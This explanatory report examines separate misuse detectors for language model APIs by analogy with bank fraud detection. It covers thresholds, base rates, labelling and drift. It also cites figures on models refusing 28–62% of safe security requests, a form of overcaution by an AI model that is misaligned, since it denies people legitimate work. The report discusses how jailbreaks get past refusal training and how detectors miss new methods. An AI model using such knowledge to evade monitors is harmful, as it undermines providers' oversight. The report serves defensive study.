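# Separate misuse detectors for language model APIs: the fraud detection approach

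## The proposal: a second system that watches how a model is used

A general-purpose model is a large language model that can attempt almost any text task, from translating a contract to finding the fault in a program. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to their models through an application programming interface, or API, which lets a customer's software send requests to the model and receive replies. Some customers use that access to do harm. One response is the fraud detection approach, in which the provider runs a second, much narrower system alongside the general-purpose model to score traffic for signs of misuse, roughly as a card company scores payments for signs of theft. The provider then delays, blocks or investigates whatever scores too high.

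In this report, "fraud detection" means using the methods of a payment fraud team, with its scores, thresholds, account histories and investigators, to detect misuse of any kind. For example, in *Real-time API abuse prevention for SaaS and AI platforms*, the payments company Stripe offers its fraud scoring to AI businesses. The term could also mean catching customers who use a model to commit fraud. According to *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), criminals have reportedly used language models to get remote jobs under false identities, profile victims and write phishing messages. Catching them is part of the wider task, which also includes finding people who want malware or weapons.

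### What the provider of an API can see

A model offered through an API stays on the provider's servers. Each use is a separate transaction in which the customer's program sends text and the provider checks the account, runs the model, returns text and adds the cost to a bill. Every exchange (a request and its reply) passes through the provider's machines, so the provider can monitor use without access to anyone else's computer.

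In *Monitoring Misuse for Accountable 'Artificial Intelligence as a Service'*, Javadi, Cloete and colleagues (2020) listed the data available to a company that rents out ready-made AI models. The company has the request and the response, along with metadata such as the start time, the size of the input, the computing resources used and the customer's IP address. It also has the by-products of processing and anything it can derive from the other data, such as a profile of how a given customer normally behaves. Javadi and colleagues also checked the price lists of Amazon, Microsoft and Google and found that all three billed by use. A provider that charges per call already counts calls, so it already has part of what it needs to monitor for misuse.

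Payment details and timing can help show that several accounts belong together. In February 2026 Anthropic described campaigns in which other AI companies collected replies from its model Claude in bulk to copy its abilities. Anthropic traced the campaigns to particular companies through IP addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure. It attributed one campaign, of more than 150,000 exchanges, to the Chinese company DeepSeek. The accounts in that campaign were active in synchronized patterns and shared payment methods, which the text of a single exchange would not have revealed.

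Providers have incomplete information about how their models are used. Many API customers are companies whose products have thousands of users, and the provider knows only the company's account. OpenAI therefore recommends, but does not require, that these customers attach a "safety identifier" to each request, a stable code for the end user that does not reveal their name. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud service, lets some customers with confidential material opt out of having staff read their traffic, and concedes that this may make detection less accurate.

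The proposal is for models that stay behind an API, because once a model's weights are public, the provider can no longer see how it is used. Weights are the numbers that training sets inside a model, and anyone who has the file can run the model on their own hardware. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, points out that the developer then has no way to monitor or police use directly. The user can also retrain the model to remove its safety features, and the developer cannot take the file back. *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (2023), a study of propaganda made with language models, also states that monitoring and penalties are impossible after a download. Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, one of the fuller versions of the fraud detection approach, excludes open source models as a problem that needs other remedies.

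### Two lines of defence

Misuse here means a customer's use of a model to do serious harm or break the provider's rules, such as by running scams, writing malware or seeking help with weapons. Providers first try to stop it through refusal training, which teaches the general-purpose model itself to decline harmful requests. In the Google DeepMind paper *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) call this sort of training the first line of defence, but judge that current techniques are not robust enough to prevent all misuse. Determined users still find ways to get a trained model to comply.

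The second line of defence is a detector and the actions tied to it, which keep working after the model has failed to refuse. A detector is a separate system that scores traffic for signs of misuse. Engineers also call it a monitor, classifier, guard or filter. It is a narrow AI whose single task is to tell misuse from ordinary use.

A refusal deals with only one request, and the customer can reword it and try again. A flag goes to the provider, which can keep it on record and hold it against the account. Redwood Research's plan uses this by monitoring for both harmful requests and attempts to get around refusals, and customers can lose their accounts for either.

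### One request from start to finish

Suppose a customer's application passes on a request to examine some server code and list the weaknesses an attacker could exploit. This is a dual-use request. The server's owner and an attacker would type the same words, so you can't tell from the text which of them sent it.

The model's refusal training may lead it to refuse the request. Suppose it answers instead, because reviewing code for weaknesses is everyday security work. Meanwhile, the detector reads the exchange (in some systems only the request) and produces a score, *s*. Some detectors are themselves language models. Others are probes, very small classifiers that read the general-purpose model's internal activations. A provider can chain the two kinds in a cascade so that the one that needs more compute runs only on the doubtful cases. In every design, the provider sets a threshold, τ, in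 advance, and the system flags the exchange if *s* > τ.

Two numbers describe how well a detector does at a given threshold:

- catch rate = misuse that the detector flags ÷ all misuse in the traffic
- false positive rate = legitimate traffic that the detector flags ÷ all legitimate traffic

Researchers also call the catch rate recall, and many report its complement, the false negative rate, which is the share of misuse the detector misses. Lowering τ raises both the catch rate and the false positive rate, or leaves one of them unchanged. Precision, the share of flags that are real misuse, depends on both rates and on how common misuse is (the base rate).

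Kramár and colleagues give real values for a probe that looks for help with cyberattacks in requests to Google's Gemini. At the threshold they chose, it caught about 91% of short attack requests. It wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding requests, but 6.7% of innocent security questions that resemble attacks, which include requests to review code for weaknesses. The example request therefore belongs to the group with the highest false alarm rate among short requests. This higher rate was partly deliberate, because the formula that set the threshold counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack, but a false alarm on an innocent security question less than half as much as a missed attack. A provider with other priorities would have chosen a different threshold.

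When the score crosses the threshold, the response depends on the provider and how sure it is of misuse. In the checks OpenAI introduced with GPT-5, the mildest step is to hold back the reply while it runs further tests. The text begins to appear only if the tests pass. An organisation whose requests repeatedly reach a high risk level gets an error and a warning email. If the requests continue past a set period, usually seven days, OpenAI ends the organisation's access to the model. If a clear violation traces back to one safety identifier, OpenAI can block that person without blocking the customer's other users. Under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, security work like the example can lead to a temporary loss of access while the company reviews the activity. The page acknowledges that the checks may occasionally flag legitimate research, and it directs customers who think they wrongly lost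 access to the support desk.

Microsoft reviews flagged use before it penalises a customer. A second AI model usually rereads a sample of the flagged exchanges, authorised employees review the cases it cannot settle with confidence, and the customer normally gets a chance to explain before any suspension. Redwood Research suggests another option for requests with middling scores, which is to fall back to a less capable model that could not help much with the harm in question.

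The threshold can apply to an account as well as to a single exchange. Microsoft runs both a filter that scores each exchange as it happens and an abuse monitor that looks for recurring behaviour in a customer's traffic. OpenAI can consider an account's recent activity as well as the request itself when deciding whether a cybersecurity or biology request gets extra checks. Gizmodo reported that OpenAI described its investigations as focusing more on patterns of behaviour than on isolated interactions.

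### How the approach took shape

Proposals to monitor AI customers predate the sale of large language models. When Javadi and colleagues published in early 2020, the models for rent did jobs such as recognising faces, translating text and transcribing speech. The paper's worked examples came from surveillance, such as an unusually high rate of face-detection requests or repeated searches for one person across many images. Its design included a Misuse Detector, which worked from usage records. For kinds of misuse that nobody had foreseen, Javadi and colleagues proposed anomaly detection, which network security teams use to spot intruders from changes in traffic. They wrote that such patterns would often only indicate possible misuse, but that this was better than having no information.

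In June 2020 OpenAI opened an API for GPT-3 and at first relied on controlling who could use it and for what. According to Shevlane, OpenAI treated some uses, such as extracting keywords from a passage, as generally safe, banned others, such as spam, and judged the rest case by case. It could enforce these rules because it could monitor what customers did and block those who broke them. Shevlane calls this arrangement "structured access", a term that covers any deployment in which the developer lets people use a model's capabilities without giving them the model itself. Monitoring was one of several controls, along with vetting, rate limits and quotas.

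In *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), OpenAI reported that over two years it had stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3, many of them for purposes it had not expected or had not expected to be common. It had prepared for misleading political content and malware, but it also found people promoting dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies. A cap on the length of generated text, an early precaution against propaganda, had little effect on violations. By then OpenAI had built its own classifiers for hate speech, violence, self-harm and other forbidden content. It had also abolished the API's waiting list, saying it had grown more confident that it could detect and respond to misuse, so detection partly replaced vetting users before they got access.

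A year later OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) described a system much like a fraud department. It combined automated classifiers, some learned and some built from fixed rules, with human reviewers who checked the classifiers' work. OpenAI issued warnings, suspensions and bans for repeat offenders, and its staff investigated anomalies in API traffic to learn about new kinds of abuse. IBM followed in 2024 with a library of compact classifiers that detect various harms, intended for cases where building safeguards into the deployed model is not feasible. Providers also began to publish what they caught, as in the case studies in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025). In January 2026 Kramár and colleagues wrote that separate classifiers on requests and replies were "now standard for frontier models", the most capable models of their day. Google had used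 their findings in the probes it runs on Gemini.

### The argument in four premises

Reduced to its steps, the case for relying on a detector as well as on refusal training has four premises.

1. Detecting misuse is an easier problem than building a general-purpose model. The model has to respond well to anything a customer might ask. The detector has only to sort exchanges into misuse and ordinary use, so a system far smaller than the model could do it, at a cost the provider can bear on all its traffic.

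2. A separate detector fails on different cases from the model. A request that gets past refusal training then still stands a fair chance of setting off the detector, and a customer bent on misuse has to defeat both at once. Redwood Research extends the idea to a whole set of detectors, which could differ in the model underneath, in their training data and in how much of the exchange each one sees.

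3. Serious misuse takes many requests, so an imperfect detector is enough. Redwood Research assumes that people without expert training would need hundreds of answers, perhaps thousands, before a model gave them substantial help with a biological weapon. Its illustration uses a smaller number. If a plot takes 100 requests and each carries a separate 5% chance of detection, the chance that all of them slip through is 0.95 multiplied by itself 100 times, about 0.6%. The provider catches the plotter 99.4% of the time with a detector that misses nineteen harmful requests in twenty.

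4. The provider can act on a flag in time. It has to hold the reply, close the account or call the police while the customer still needs more from the model, and the penalty has to stick. *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* notes how low the penalty could be if a banned user need only register a new email address and sign up again. Redwood Research's plan would take biology data out of the main model's training and offer a version that knows biology through a separate connection. To use that version a customer would have to pass an identity check, which banks call "know your customer": the provider verifies who a customer is, for instance from a passport, before granting access, so that a banned user cannot easily open a second account and investigators have a name.

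## What payment fraud detection teaches, and where the comparison fails

Banks have used narrow detectors against payment fraud since at least the 1990s, and still do, even though the detectors miss a good deal of fraud and stop some honest payments. According to the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* from UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, the industry prevented £1.68 billion of unauthorised fraud in 2025, or 70p of every £1 that criminals tried to take without the account holder's consent. So an imperfect detector can be well worth running. But banks also have customers who report fraud and losses they can add up, and a company that sells access to a language model mostly has neither.

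### How a bank checks a payment

*Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2017) described a system modelled on one in daily use at a payments company. The card terminal first checks the PIN, balance and card status, which takes a few milliseconds. A small set of rules, written by hand, then blocks plainly fraudulent payments. These rules have to be very precise, since every false alarm blocks an honest customer's payment. Payments that pass the rules go through, and the remaining checks happen afterwards.

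A payment request contains little more than a merchant, a card number, an amount and a time, so the system adds the customer's history, such as average spending, the number of purchases that day and the place of the last one. This lets it detect a payment that looks normal by itself but is unusual for that customer. Further handwritten rules then score this fuller record. In one invented example, a payment gets a fraud score of 0.95 if the same card was used on another continent less than an hour before. A statistical model trained on past payments also estimates the probability of fraud, and the riskiest cases go to investigators, who phone the cardholder. If the payment was fraudulent, the company blocks the card at once and the investigators usually check the card's other recent payments.

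Investigators have time for very few of these calls. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Carcillo, Le Borgne and colleagues, 2018) set the limit at 100 alerts a day because of cost and the way the work was organised. The threshold is then the score of the day's hundredth-riskiest case, so it is determined by staffing.

The British bank Monzo can step in before money leaves a customer's account. Its *Building a reactive Fraud Prevention Platform* describes detectors that output only a suspected fraud type and a confidence level. Separate pieces of code propose responses, such as a warning screen or an investigation, and a final one chooses among them. Engineers can therefore replace a detector without changing the responses. They can also cap how often the system takes a given action, so that a bug can't send every payment to the investigators.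 A model provider could copy both features directly.

Monzo also uses a language model for a limited part of the process. According to Monzo's *Combining generative AI and predictive modelling to fight financial crime*, a customer making a payment with a high fraud probability gets a short questionnaire and can attach evidence such as an invoice. The language model turns the answers into structured data, such as whether the customer's story is consistent. A conventional statistical model uses that data to produce a second fraud probability. The system combines the two probabilities to decide whether a person should review the case. The whole step takes under ten seconds. Monzo says that with this step it prevents over 20% more authorised frauds (those in which a criminal tricks the customer into making the payment) and sends fewer legitimate payments to human reviewers.

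The bank does not ask the language model whether a payment is fraudulent, because it finds that such models are poor at producing calibrated probabilities. A detector is calibrated if, among the payments it scores at 2%, about 2% turn out to be fraud. This weakness matters for misuse detectors that are language models, because choosing a threshold depends on knowing what a score means.

### How confirmed cases retrain the system

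To retrain its statistical model, a bank needs labels, a record of which past payments were fraudulent. In the system that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues describe, labels come from three places. Investigators record what the cardholder told them. Other cardholders find a strange payment on their statement and dispute it, sometimes weeks later. If nobody disputes a payment within some period, perhaps a month, the system counts it as genuine.

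The investigators' labels are the most recent, but they cover only payments that the system had already flagged as suspicious. A model trained on them alone learns little about ordinary payments. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues therefore trained one model on recent investigations and another on older, more complete records, then averaged the two models' probabilities. This approach was effective in experiments on more than 75 million online card payments.

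Investigators could get more representative labels by also checking some payments that look safe. But Carcillo and colleagues point out that each call made for learning leaves one fewer for likely frauds, and no working fraud team can justify choosing its cases at random.

### When misuse is rare, most flags are false

Suppose a detector scores *N* exchanges. Call the base rate *b*, the catch rate *c* and the false positive rate *f*. The traffic contains *bN* cases of misuse, of which the detector flags *cbN*. It also contains (1 − *b*)*N* legitimate exchanges, of which the detector wrongly flags *f*(1 − *b*)*N*. Precision is the true flags divided by all flags, and *N* cancels out:

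precision = *cb* ÷ (*cb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

When *b* is very small, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first. *Statistical Fraud Detection* (Bolton and Hand, 2002), a review of the field, gives the example of a system that correctly classifies 99% of fraudulent records and 99% of legitimate ones. If one record in 1,000 is fraudulent, only about 9 of every 100 records it flags are fraudulent.

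A provider might handle 100 million exchanges a day with a detector that catches 90% of misuse and wrongly flags 0.05% of legitimate traffic. If one exchange in a million is misuse, there are 100 cases a day. The detector flags 90 of them, along with about 50,000 legitimate exchanges, so its precision is about 0.2%. If one exchange in a thousand is misuse, the same detector has a precision of about 64%.

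| Base rate | Misuse per day | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | 200,000 | 180,000 | 49,900 | 78% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 | 90,000 | 49,950 | 64% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 9,000 | 49,995 | 15% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 100 | 90 | 50,000 | 0.2% |

The rate in the top row is close to the share of fraud in the card payments that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues studied. Monzo puts its rate at one transaction in 10,000. Nobody outside a model provider knows the equivalent rate for misuse. It must vary widely with the kind of misuse, since scams are surely more common than attempts to build a weapon. It also depends on whether the provider counts exchanges or accounts, because one account may send many harmful requests.

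Raising the catch rate barely improves precision in the bottom row. Precision would still be about 0.2% if the detector caught all 100 cases, but halving the false positive rate would almost double it. To make half the flags correct, the provider would need a false positive rate of about one in 1.1 million, more than 500 times lower than in the example.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) reached the same conclusion about software that looks for break-ins to computer networks. Its example is a small network that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten records. Even if the software caught every intrusion and wrongly flagged only one harmless record in 100,000, about a third of its alarms would be false. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, about 98% would be false.

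Axelsson also worried about the person who receives the alarms. Research on operators in places such as power stations and paper mills suggested that most people stop trusting a device well before half its alarms are false. Nobody had run such experiments on computer security staff at the time, so the exact figure for them is uncertain. But a reviewer of misuse flags at 0.2% precision would see roughly 550 innocent exchanges for each harmful one, a far higher share of false alarms than in any of those studies.

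The volume of work is a problem too. At ten minutes a flag, 50,000 flags would keep more than 1,000 people busy for eight hours a day. A provider would have to put a less labor-intensive check between the detector and the reviewers, as Monzo does with its questionnaire. Suppose an automatic second check keeps 90% of the true flags and clears 99% of the false ones. The reviewers would then get 81 true flags and about 500 false ones, a precision of 14%. This assumes the second check doesn't repeat the first detector's mistakes.

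### Setting the threshold by cost

Low precision doesn't settle whether a flag is worth raising, because the two kinds of mistake have different costs. Let *p* be the probability that an exchange is misuse, C_false the cost of a false flag and C_miss the cost of a miss. Flagging the exchange has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_false, and letting it pass has an expected cost of *p* × C_miss. Flagging is cheaper when

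*p* > C_false ÷ (C_false + C_miss)

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives this rule for cases where correct decisions incur no loss. If a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a false flag, the provider should flag any exchange whose probability of misuse is above 1 in 10,001, or about 0.01%. By that standard, the detector with 0.2% precision is worth using. Each day, its 50,000 false flags cause 50,000 units of loss, and its 90 catches prevent 900,000. But the rule applies to each exchange separately, so the lowest-scoring flags might still not be worth raising.

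Elkan's example shows how a bank can fill in the costs. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the bank the whole amount, and approving a legitimate one earns it 2%. Refusing a legitimate payment costs $20 in customer annoyance, while refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20 because it may prevent further fraud. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $50 payment if the probability of fraud is above 23%, but a $1,000 payment if it is above 4%, so it can make sense to refuse a large payment that is probably legitimate.

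The rule requires the probability that an exchange is misuse, but a detector's score may not be that probability. Because misuse is so scarce, a provider might train its detector on equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples. A score of 0.99 would then mean a 99% probability of misuse only if half of all exchanges were misuse. Elkan derives the correction for a different base rate, assuming that harmful and harmless exchanges each look the same in real traffic as they did in training. If one exchange in a million is misuse, a score of 0.99 becomes a probability of 0.0099%. That is just under the threshold of 1 in 10,001 (about 0.01%), so the provider should let the exchange pass.

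Even a corrected score is unreliable if the detector is poorly calibrated. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) notes that fixed cost thresholds can't guarantee error rates when a classifier is overconfident. To avoid this problem, a bank can skip the formula, try every possible threshold on its many known cases and keep the one with the lowest misclassification cost, a method described in *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020).

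### Complaints and losses

In card fraud, the customer is usually the victim, so cardholders have every reason to report payments they didn't make and to answer an investigator's questions honestly. The holder of a flagged API account, however, is usually the suspect. The provider can still ask what the work was for, but a scammer will have an answer ready. The main exception is a stolen account, whose real owner is a victim and may well notice the bill.

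Some victims of model misuse do complain, but not to the model provider. Someone who loses money to a scam goes to the bank or the police, and probably doesn't know whether a language model wrote the messages. Banks also see only part of the scam. UK Finance reports that 66% of scams that trick people into making a payment begin online, where the bank can't see them. A model provider may see the messages being drafted but never learn of the payment. Other kinds of misuse, such as research towards a weapon, may have no victim until it is too late to prevent the harm.

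This makes the bank's rule for unreported cases risky to apply to language models. A month without a dispute is decent evidence that a card payment was genuine, but the absence of complaints over the same period is little evidence that an exchange with a model was legitimate. If the provider counted all such exchanges as legitimate, it would train each new version of the detector to treat the misuse that earlier versions missed as ordinary use.

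A random audit wouldn't fill the gap either. At a base rate of one in a million, reviewers would have to read ten million exchanges to find about ten cases of misuse. The provider therefore has no direct way to measure its catch rate in live traffic. It can measure the detector's performance on test cases and count how many flags are correct, but neither figure includes misuse that nobody noticed.

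Misuse of a language model API is more like money laundering than card fraud. Bolton and Hand observe that card fraud comes to light fairly early, whereas it may take years to establish that a transfer was part of a laundering scheme. A single transfer rarely looks criminal, so investigators have to find the pattern across many. The authorities also had trouble with volume, because American banks had to report every currency transaction above $10,000 and by 1994 were filing over 10 million reports a year.

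Payment losses are also easy to measure in money, and they can often be refunded. The consumer organisation Which? says that victims of unauthorised fraud almost always get their money back. For scams in which the customer made the payment, UK Finance reports that banks reimbursed 88% of the losses covered by new British rules in the first year. A refund doesn't undo the distress or recover the money from the criminal, but it limits the victim's loss and gives the bank a direct financial reason to improve its detector. A model provider can close an account, but it can't take back an answer that the customer has already read.

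The provider also can't easily estimate C_miss. The harm from one missed request for weapons help depends on how likely the customer was to succeed, how much the answer helped and how many people might die. Reasonable estimates could differ by a factor of 100 or more, and the threshold is sensitive to such differences. If a miss is a million times as bad as a false flag, the threshold falls to about one in a million, which is the base rate in the worked example. The provider would then have grounds to flag an average exchange before running any detector on it. The formula is still useful for showing how much worse than a false flag a miss would have to be to justify a given threshold, but it can't show how much worse a miss actually is.

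The gravest kinds of misuse have the fewest examples. Banks have a mild version of this problem. Monzo's *Representation Learning for Enhanced Fraud Detection* describes an experiment in which the bank left one type of card fraud out of the training data and then tested three models on it. All three did worse than on the types they had seen, but a neural network that had learned several related tasks at once, such as detecting fraud and naming its type, caught substantially more of the unfamiliar fraud than the other two. This suggests that a detector can apply some of what it learns from common misuse to rare misuse. But Monzo had real cases of the missing type to test on, while a provider worried about biological weapons may have none.

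A provider could train and test its misuse detector on invented cases. FedPayments Improvement's *Transforming Fraud Detection with Generative AI*, from the US Federal Reserve's payments programme, suggests that banks do this for fraud, using generative AI to make realistic examples. For the worst kinds of misuse, a provider may have little choice. But a high catch rate on invented cases shows only that the detector recognises misuse its designers imagined, which may not resemble what a real attacker would type.

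### Opponents who adapt

Payment fraud detection and misuse detection both face opponents who change tactics. After American banks began reporting large currency transactions, launderers rearranged their deposits to avoid the reports. Bolton and Hand mention the pessimistic view that only incompetent launderers get caught. In Britain, losses to impersonation and invoice scams fell to record lows in 2025, while losses to purchase, investment and romance scams rose to record highs. UK Finance takes this as evidence that criminals' tactics evolve.

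Legitimate behaviour changes as well. Cardholders spend differently during the holidays, and people ask more of a language model as they find out what it can do. Statisticians call all these changes drift. If a detector isn't updated, it gradually becomes less suited to current traffic and produces more misses, more false flags or both.

Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, measured how jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get past a language model's refusal training, changed over time. They collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 ordinary requests from February to December 2023 and trained a detector on the first month. Over the next nine months its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. Retraining the detector each week on its own labels for the latest requests, without new human labels, cut the miss rate from 4% to 0.3% at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

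This is encouraging for a provider with no one to report misuse, but the study's conditions were favourable. Roughly one request in six was a jailbreak, a far higher share than in the worked example, where a false positive rate of 0.1% would mean 100,000 false flags a day. The jailbreaks came from public collections, and the study assumed that attackers either didn't know about the detector or weren't trying to evade it. Piet and colleagues also found that self-labelling works only while jailbreaks change gradually. A detector that fails to recognise a completely new method will label it harmless and then be trained on that wrong label.

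For new methods, they built a second system that separates the suspected jailbreak from the original request, attaches it to questions already known to be harmful, and checks whether a model answers them. This system missed 4.1% of jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 1%, which was more than the retrained detector missed, but it found some new kinds that the detector had not. The test in effect provides the evidence that a cardholder's complaint provides in payment fraud. It works because a jailbreak either gets past refusal training or doesn't. It wouldn't show whether a dual-use request, such as the one about server code, is misuse, because the model may answer that without any jailbreak.

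## Is detecting misuse easier than building a general model?

The first premise of the fraud detection approach is that detecting misuse is easier than building a general-purpose model. Banks can pick out suspicious payments with a fairly simple statistical model, but every payment is recorded in the same few fields. A misuse detector has to handle anything a customer can type, from a legal contract to a question about virology.

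### Three senses of narrow

A detector can be narrow in its output, returning only a score or a label however long the exchange is. It can be narrow in its domain if, for example, it checks only for help with biological weapons. It can also be narrow in its ability if it is a small model that has learned some patterns from its training data and can handle little beyond them.

A detector can have a narrow output, a narrow domain or little understanding without having the other two properties. A list of banned words has no understanding but can cover every domain. A large general-purpose model told to answer only "0" or "1" is narrow only in its output. A detector for biological weapons has a narrow domain, but it may have to follow a discussion of virus culture that most university graduates couldn't follow.

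Detectors that are narrow in ability take little computing power to run, because they can use small models. But a detector can be narrow in the other two ways, giving only a score or covering only a few kinds of harm, and still need broad ability, so a far smaller system may not be enough. A jury in a fraud trial has only two verdicts to choose from, but it may need weeks of evidence and some grasp of accounting to choose the right one.

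Small detectors work for some kinds of text. *Detectors for Safe and Reliable LLMs* (Achintalwar, Alvarado Garcia et al., 2024) describes IBM's detectors as "compact and easy-to-build". They have around 30 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, while a large language model has billions. One looks for profanity and openly hateful language, which is usually recognizable from the words themselves. Another looks for implicit hate, which contains no obvious slur. In IBM's internal trial, users found that this detector often flagged innocent text.

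### Reasons to expect an easier task

A detector only has to choose between misuse and ordinary use, while a general-purpose model may have to write thousands of words, any of which could be wrong. But a yes-or-no question can be hard to answer, such as whether a program contains a security flaw or whether a mathematical conjecture is true. To classify an exchange correctly, a detector has to understand it, in whatever language, jargon or computer code the customer used.

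Training a fairly small model specifically to classify text can let it match a stronger one. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes a test in which models read a text alongside several written policies. A model scored a point only if it matched the reference labels for every policy. The general-purpose model gpt-oss-20b did so 32.1% of the time. After OpenAI trained it further as a classifier, it reached 43.6%, about level with the more capable GPT-5-thinking at 43.2%. But the classifier was built from a general-purpose model, and at about 20 billion parameters it was more than 600 times the size of IBM's detectors.

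Detecting misuse may also be easier because a provider may only need to cover a few domains. If it mainly fears a biological attack, it can ignore customers who want help with a wedding speech. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes how the company narrows its own checks by subject. In biology and self-harm, small, fast classifiers find the exchanges that touch on the subject, and a larger reasoning model then judges them. The small classifiers therefore only have to recognise a subject, which matters because OpenAI says that highly nuanced domains are difficult for smaller classifiers.

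Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor write in AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property* that phishing emails "are just regular emails". Such an email might mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to open a link, but the harm is in the linked page, which the model never sees. A model could refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all, and a detector that reads the same text has the same problem. They extend the argument to biology, where most of an attacker's questions would be about synthetic biology in general.

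Sexual images of children are one exception, because they are harmful whoever asks for them. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to the essay, also objects to blanket statements about where safety measures belong. But a narrow domain helps most when its subject is rare in ordinary traffic, which may be the case for some work on dangerous pathogens but not for sales emails.

A more general argument for the premise is that recognising something is easier than producing it. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike gives the example of bugs in a large codebase. People are bad at finding them, but if a language model points to a possible bug, a person can check much more easily whether it is real. Similarly, anyone can check a completed Sudoku grid in a minute or two, however long it took to solve.

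This works when there is something definite to check and a clear test for it. Misuse detection sometimes offers both. A detector can recognise that a reply contains malware without being able to write malware or finding out whether it runs. Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) built a test set of harmful replies for *BELLS-O*, a comparison of detectors, without checking whether the harmful claims were accurate. They reasoned that a detector's task is to classify intent and content, not to audit facts. A detector can therefore skip some of the work an expert would have to do to write the reply.

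In Leike's example, though, something has already found the suspicious line of code. A detector scanning traffic isn't told where to look, so it is more like the person searching for the bug. The person who reviews its flags has an easier task, provided each flag comes with an explanation.

Recognition is also harder when an opponent chooses the case. It is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but Alan Turing proved that no method can tell, for every possible program, whether it will stop. A customer bent on misuse needs only one wording that the detector misses. But the detector doesn't have to be perfect. Reviewing a scientific paper is easier than writing one partly because nobody expects the reviewer to find every error.

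Finally, a provider can generate training examples instead of collecting them. IBM did this for text that stigmatises people, because it had little real data. But the examples came from large language models, so the small detector learned from a general-purpose model's knowledge. The detector's quality therefore depends on general-purpose models, and building it is not an easier project that could have succeeded without them. This dependence isn't a serious problem for a company that already has such a model.

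Generated examples also have faults that a detector can learn. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents a multilingual detector, notes that many synthetic datasets contain too few harmless prompts worded like harmful ones. A detector trained on such data may learn to flag harmless prompts because of their wording.

Waibl and colleagues found a subtler problem in their own test. A small model from the company Mistral caught about 97% of the harmful prompts, more than any other system. Another Mistral model had written some of those prompts, and the small model was apparently recognizing that model's style. When other software paraphrased the generated prompts, the small model's catch rate fell to 94%, while no other system's score changed much.

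OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, the reasoning models it trained to apply a written policy. This suggests that a well-trained specialised classifier can do better than a more flexible model when the task is stable and well documented, but the worst misuse is rarely well documented.

### Hard cases

A defender and an intruder can type exactly the same words, as with the request to review server code. OpenAI acknowledges in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) that restrictions meant to prevent harm have hindered legitimate work because of this ambiguity. The pseudonymous writer lemonhope argued in *Distinguishing misuse is difficult and uncomfortable* (2023) that nobody can tell whether a single query is malicious without more context.

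Real requests often include a reason, but the reason may not show whether a request is misuse. In *Same Request, Different Boundary*, Yang, Hong and colleagues (2026) collected 150 questions from a public forum on computer security. One came from a person who said they were testing their own website with a password-guessing tool and wanted to get around the site's limit on login attempts. Three security experts classified the question as high-risk and thought a model should refuse it. That may be a sensible rule, since anyone can type "my website", but the person may well have been telling the truth. The experts had only the text, which didn't show who owned the site.

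A more capable detector wouldn't solve this problem, because the exchange doesn't contain the missing fact. OpenAI researchers had the same difficulty when they sorted prompts into benign, dual-use and malicious for *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025). They concede that intent can be "relatively subjective" and that their classifier leaned towards caution, labelling some arguably dual-use prompts malicious. To do better, a provider needs information from outside the text, such as the customer's identity or the account's history.

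A provider can instead ask how much a correct answer would help an attacker, whoever the customer is. It can judge this from the text, but often only with a specialist's help. Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026) tried this in *CyberDualEval* with 430 software vulnerabilities. For each, a model had to write a proof of concept, a minimal demonstration that the flaw is real. Three security experts, averaging more than five years' practical experience, graded each request by how much work a successful answer would leave for an attacker. The lowest grade was for a demonstration that only triggers the bug, and the highest was for one that already amounts to a working attack.

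The grades did track how useful the demonstrations were for building attacks. Saebo and colleagues asked two models to build working attacks, with and without a successful demonstration to start from. Demonstrations in the highest grade raised one model's successes from 15 to 26 out of 27. No attempts in the lowest grade succeeded.

But the experts often disagreed. When Saebo and colleagues compared their grades in pairs, only 52.5% matched exactly. After they reduced the four grades to "safe" and "risky", 17.6% of pairs still differed. A provider can train a detector on the majority view, but the detector's measured accuracy will then depend partly on which experts the provider hired.

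The general-purpose models also struggled to tell risky requests from safe ones. Of seven models whose weights are not public, five refused every risky request but also refused between 28% and 62% of the safe ones. These figures measure refusals rather than a detector's scores, and the companies may have chosen to be cautious. Still, the results suggest that high general ability doesn't guarantee good judgement in a specialist domain.

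Harmless requests in suspicious wording are a different kind of hard case, because the text contains enough information to classify them correctly. For example, a novelist might put a question about pancakes inside a long story that resembles a jailbreak. A person who understands the story can see that the request is harmless, but a detector that has only learned what jailbreaks look like will probably flag it. A more capable detector should make fewer of these mistakes.

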